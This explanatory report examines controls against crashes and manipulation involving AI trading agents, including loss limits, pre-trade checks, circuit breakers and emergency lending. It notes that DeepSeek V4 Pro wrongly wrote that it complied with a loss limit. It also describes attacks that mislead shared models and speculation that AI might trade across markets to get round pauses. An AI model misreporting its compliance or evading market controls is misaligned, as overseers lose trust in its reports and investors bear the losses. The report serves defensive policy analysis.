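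Margin requirements restrict an attacker with little money, and they also affect how close other investors are to a forced sale. The fund in the earlier fire-sale example had leverage of 10, the most its lenders allowed, so any fall in price forced it to sell. With the same capital but leverage of 8, it wouldn't have to sell until the price had fallen by about 2.8%. An attacker who could push the price down by only 2% would trigger no forced sales and make nothing. Since the gilt crisis, UK regulators have applied this idea to liability-driven investment funds, which they expect to hold enough spare collateral to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

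Such reserves help only if funds build them in calm times. An exchange that raises its margins during a crisis protects itself against traders who can't pay, but it also forces some traders to sell. Keeping margins high all the time avoids the sudden increase but costs honest traders money even in calm markets.

### Checks on each order

Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and block any that exceed a preset limit or look like mistakes. A failure at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, showed the need for these checks in August 2012. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls.

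A check can also stop only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the remaining $189 billion to a program that sells gradually. The program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order, and Sweden's main share index had briefly fallen by about 8%. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million, partly because it had no absolute block on an order that large.

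These controls catch orders that are too big, whatever the reason for them, but a manipulator who places many small orders may pass every check. They protect better against a malfunction than against a patient attacker, although they limit how much harm either can do in a minute.

If a language-model agent's loss limit is only a written instruction, such as to stop after losing 5%, the model may misread or ignore it. A separate program between the model and the broker can reject an order even if the model wrongly writes that it complies with the rules, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did.

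*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) rates 15 academic designs for trading agents. Four ratings cover how well an agent would foresee a crash, react to it, contain its losses and recover. Three cover protection against false information, direct attacks on the agent, and harm that a compromised agent might do to others. Twelve designs earned no credit on at least one of the first four ratings. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond, and none described a design that both traced where news came from and checked it against another source.

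Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the model. In four of the seven, the code lacked a component that the design's own paper or documentation described, such as QuantAgent's agent responsible for risk.

The ratings are a rough guide. Ratings based on the code matched those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases, and a language model that rated the same designs disagreed with the human experts 53% of the time. None of the published code can place orders with a broker without changes, so anyone who adds that ability could add limits too. Trading firms may use much better private systems. But the most popular design has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Robinhood, an American retail broker, reported over 150,000 accounts for agentic trading by September 2026. Some of the account owners may well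 have copied a published design without adding the limits it lacked.

### What an agent may do, and who answers for it

A firm could try to train an agent so that its objectives don't favor a crash. Breeden suggested using simulations to explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For a trading program, this might mean reducing its reward whenever its trades moved a price in favor of its other positions.

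To set the penalty, the firm would need to know how the price would have moved without those trades, which SEBI and Jane Street dispute. The program would accept too small a penalty and keep making the trades, but it might stop trading altogether if the penalty were too large. Danielsson and Uthemann add that rewards and punishments designed for people have less effect on software that responds only to its own objective. Supervisors would have to monitor both the firm's staff and a system that the staff may not understand.

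Restricting an agent's permissions is a cruder approach but easier to enforce. A fund can prevent an agent from selling short, buying options or posting online, whatever goals it has learned. But the agent then can't use short sales or options to reduce the fund's risk. A ban on short positions also wouldn't stop every scheme, since the programs that built bubbles together could profit by owning an asset and selling it before the price fell.

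In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee argue mathematically for removing dangerous abilities in advance. They estimate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far it would spread. They prove that detection cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible and no review can catch the action in time. Prevention also lasts longer, because even a cleverer attacker can't use an ability the agent lacks, while a detection system needs constant improvement to keep up.

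This proof relies heavily on the assumption that no review can intercept the action, which applies to only part of the damage from market stress. An exchange can sometimes cancel a trade, and a price can recover within minutes. But a failed bank rarely reopens, and an investor whose broker sold everything when prices were lowest may not get the shares back.

A firm can also let an agent act freely but require a person to approve risky actions. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) issued a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposing 12 practices in areas such as governance, testing and human oversight. In the final guidance, published on 15 October, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight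 of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The guidance is finished, but it isn't law. In its June report, the Financial Stability Board (2026) called the practices a menu and said they were not an international standard. It also said it had not developed them to deal with the recent risks from frontier models, though some would help.

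Human approval works only if there are few enough requests for a person to read. A person who spends two minutes on each can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, and a trading agent could produce that many in seconds. Breeden thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything agents do. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that these limits on human review also shaped the FSB's June recommendations. Requiring approval only for unusually large positions would keep the number of requests manageable, but an agent could still avoid review by building a position in small steps unless the rule counted the total.

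Some rules also make a named firm responsible for each trading program. India's rules for retail investors, which SEBI phased in by April 2026, require every order from a trading algorithm to carry an identifier from the exchange, and they make the broker responsible for the algorithm. This makes it harder for an agent acting alone to trade shares, though the agent may use crypto instead.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose an AI registry in which financial firms would document every AI system they use for critical functions. If the entries named the underlying model, a regulator could see if fifty funds depended on the same one. European trading reports don't show this.

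### Why more agents don't spread the risk

Suppose 100 equally large funds each use a trading agent, and each agent has a 1% chance per day of selling everything by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, one fund sells per day on average, and the chance that ten or more sell on any given day is less than one in a million. If the agents all use the same model and all make the mistake at the same time, all 100 funds sell on two or three trading days a year. Splitting the same money among 200 funds doesn't make these sell-offs smaller or rarer if they all use that model.

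Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this. A shared model sets a minimum for the system's worst losses, and neither adding agents nor monitoring lowers it. Firms can lower it only by preventing the harmful action or relying less on the shared model.

Dividing the 100 funds evenly among four models whose mistakes were independent would make it almost impossible for all of them to sell by mistake on the same day. Instead, a quarter of them would sell together on about ten days a year. The average amount of mistaken selling would be the same, but a market can absorb several modest shocks more easily than one large one.

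Real models probably don't make independent mistakes, because their developers use similar data and methods. Wang and Saxena review a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In another study they review, traders based on more capable models behaved more alike after reading the same misleading commentary. Buying from four companies may therefore provide much less variety than four independent models would.

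Nagaraj and Lee also recommend segmentation, which means limiting the connections through which one agent can mislead or infect another. If each compromised agent compromises 1.2 others on average, the problem can spread through much of the network. If segmentation reduces that number to 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about five on average before it dies out. But cutting technical links doesn't stop an agent from persuading its neighbours. Agents in a market are also connected through prices, and nobody can cut that connection because every agent sees the same prices.

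An attack also becomes more profitable as more funds share a model. Suppose it costs £1 million to find a way of misleading a model, and each fund that uses the model is worth £10,000 to the attacker. The attack loses money if 50 funds use the model and makes £4 million if 500 do. Nagaraj and Lee argue that each firm will spend too little on prevention because much of the harm would fall on others, and they see this as a reason for regulation. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how many firms should be allowed to use one model.

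The UK has a regime for overseeing technology companies on which the financial system depends, but the Bank of England told MPs in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any company under it. The regime is mainly meant to keep a provider's service running, so it would not by itself prevent too many funds from relying on the same model, which could lead them all to sell even if it worked perfectly.

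### Stopping trading during a fall

EU and UK rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch. Fewer safeguards are in place for AI more broadly. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures, though the figure covers far more than trading.

A kill switch cancels orders but doesn't remove the position the system has already built. Knight Capital stopped its faulty software but still had to sell billions of dollars of unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount. A firm may also be slow to use the switch if its agent is making money from a crash.

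A circuit breaker halts trading at a preset price move, regardless of the firm's judgement. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. China introduced a stricter version on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% move and an early close after 7%.

| Date | First pause | Index's fall by the end of trading |
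|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016, China | 1:12 pm | 7.0%, after an early close |
| 7 January 2016, China | 9:42 am | 7.2%, after an early close |
| 9 March 2020, US | 9:34 am | 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020, US | 9:35 am | 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020, US | 9:30 am | 12.0% |
| 18 March 2020, US | 12:56 pm | 5.2% |

The Chinese breaker made the sell-off worse. After the first pause on 7 January, prices fell to the second limit in about two minutes. Investors knew that another small drop would lock them in until the next day, so they had a reason to sell before it happened. The authorities suspended the breaker that night, after four days of trading.

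The second US limit was much further from the first, and no fall in March 2020 reached it. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had worked as intended, and found no significant rush to sell as prices approached the limit. But shares fell well beyond 7% on two of the four days, and the market didn't reach its low until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary. The breakers kept trading orderly, but they couldn't reasonably be expected to stop prices from falling as investors reacted to real news about the pandemic.

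*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker can increase volatility and make the market more likely to fall far enough to trigger it. This could help an attacker. If a market is already down 4% and investors will panic at 5%, the attacker has to cause only the last percentage point of the fall.

Even a very short pause can work if programs are doing most of the selling. During the flash crash of May 2010, the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. A pause also helps against false news if prices fall far enough to trigger it. The false White House report of 2013 lowered share prices by only about 1%, far short of today's 7% limit.

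Individual US shares have narrower limits. For large companies, the limit is usually 5% above or below the average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. Wang and Saxena tested this rule against language-model agents. They first gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position in a share and showed them a fake headline. All three models sold everything, and did so again after reading the false press release about Emulex from 2000.

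The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions. One fake headline crashed the market every time, and the exchange's pause did not start in any of 300 runs. The 15-second requirement may be one reason, since the agents' orders all arrived at almost the same time. In a separate test without a fake headline, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

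Two controls removed both effects. One was an automatic order freeze that took effect without waiting for the language model, and the other was a strict loss limit outside the model. Speed matters because TradingAgents, one of the published designs, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. The result is good evidence for these controls in the simulated market, but 400 is not a meaningful threshold for a real one. Each simulated agent sold its whole position in a single order, while real investors would hold different amounts and check the news at different times.

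Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned, because traders couldn't easily price or buy those shares while trading in them was paused. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that advanced AI might anticipate such rules and trade across several markets to get around them. A pause in only one market would do little to stop an attacker whose profitable bet is in another.

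This argument supports the guardrails that Breeden raised in June 2026, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She asked whether they were needed but did not propose a rule. A rule that applied only to AI would be hard to write, because a falling price doesn't show who is selling. A halt for everyone would stop investors who needed cash from selling. Project Logos, a simulated market that the Bank of England is studying with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, could test such guardrails too. The project is research, and no market uses the guardrails yet.

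### Deposit insurance and emergency lending

Deposit insurance removes the reason to join a run. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 depositors, staying was the better choice as long as no more than about 26 people left early. If insurance fully covers 80 of them and they stay, the other 20 can all leave without causing the bank to fail. Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the insured limit, so insurance could do little to prevent the run there.

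On 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, US authorities guaranteed all its deposits. They did not protect its shareholders, so short sellers could still profit. A guarantee announced before the failure would have hurt short sellers, because the shares would probably have recovered. So whether a rescue removes an attacker's profit depends on whom it protects and when.

Insurance also doesn't help customers use a bank whose computers have stopped working. Breeden asked whether banks should be able to take over each other's basic services after a cyberattack, as in a Ukrainian programme from 2022. That would make it harder to cause a run by disabling a bank's computers, but in the UK it is only an idea so far.

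Central banks can lend to a bank or fund so that it doesn't have to sell assets cheaply. In January 2025 the Bank of England opened a facility that would lend to pension schemes, insurers and liability-driven investment funds against their gilts. Firms can sign up in advance, but the Bank decides when to activate it.

Danielsson and Uthemann want some central bank facilities to start automatically, because AI might make a crisis move too fast for officials to respond. They argue that traders who know the central bank will step in at a certain price won't coordinate on a strategy that pays only if the price falls further. Suppose an attacker spends £3 million to start a fall and gains £1 million for every 1% the price drops. A 6% fall would earn £3 million in profit. If a facility reliably stopped the fall at 2%, the attacker would lose £1 million and have no reason to start. If it stopped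 the fall at 5%, the attacker would still make £2 million.

A facility that starts early is therefore a better deterrent, but it would also interfere with many ordinary price falls. If the trigger were fixed and the central bank's support were certain to push prices back up, speculators could also help drive prices down to the trigger and buy just before the rebound. During the 2022 gilt crisis, hedge funds had to guess when the Bank of England would act, but with an automatic rule they would have known.

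Traders must also believe that the central bank will use the facility. Speculators broke the pound's fixed exchange rate in 1992 because Britain had limited foreign currency and a weak economy. A central bank that supports bonds in its own currency can't run out of that currency, so its promise is more credible, though it might hesitate if inflation were high. No major central bank is known to have adopted the automatic crisis facilities that Danielsson and Uthemann describe.

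Expecting central bank support can encourage funds to take on more leverage. Suppose a fund is willing to lose up to 30% of its capital. If it fears a 6% fall in prices, it can hold assets worth 5 times its capital. If it believes the central bank will stop any fall at 3%, it can hold 10 times its capital and face the same worst loss. But if the support comes late and prices fall 6%, the fund loses 60% of its capital and may have to sell far more than if it hadn't expected support.

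In spring 2020 the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of US government bonds in about four weeks, after hedge funds and other investors had rushed to sell. Hedge funds often buy these bonds with borrowed money while shorting bond futures, and by 2024 their short positions in the futures were larger than before the crisis. The rescue may have encouraged this trade, but the government had also issued far more debt, which created more opportunities for it. Authorities can reduce such risk-taking by charging a high interest rate on emergency loans and limiting leverage beforehand.

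Danielsson and Uthemann also propose direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms. Before intervening, a central bank's system would query the firms' systems about how they would respond, combine the answers, send back the result and query them again. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but it took many months. Links between AI systems could allow many more rounds, which might show that a planned intervention would start too late.

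Firms would have reasons to give misleading answers. A fund that wanted cheap support could have its system exaggerate how much it would sell. The answers would also reveal which funds were close to a forced sale, which would be very useful to an attacker if it leaked. These links don't exist yet, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect authorities would probably need private companies to supply the AI.

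### Cancelling trades and recovering profits

An exchange can sometimes undo a trade. After the flash crash in 2010, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices shortly before. Sellers in those trades got their shares back, but someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price did not.

Cancelling trades can discourage the buyers who would end a crash. Suppose a trader buys a share for £4 during a panic and, to reduce the risk, sells a similar share for £5. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader is left with a short position just as prices recover. A trader who fears this may wait until the panic is over.

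In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades after the price more than doubled in a few hours. The hedge fund Elliott and Jane Street sued over their lost profits, but the English courts sided with the exchange. The price had risen partly because traders with short positions were rushing to buy nickel back. Cancelling the trades protected those traders at the expense of people who had sold to them at the high prices.

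Taking back an attacker's profit doesn't affect honest trades, but someone must first identify the attacker and get access to the money. This is easiest when a regulated broker still holds the profit. For example, the money Jane Street deposited will still be there if SEBI wins. If an agent had already spent its profit on computing, there would be nothing to recover.
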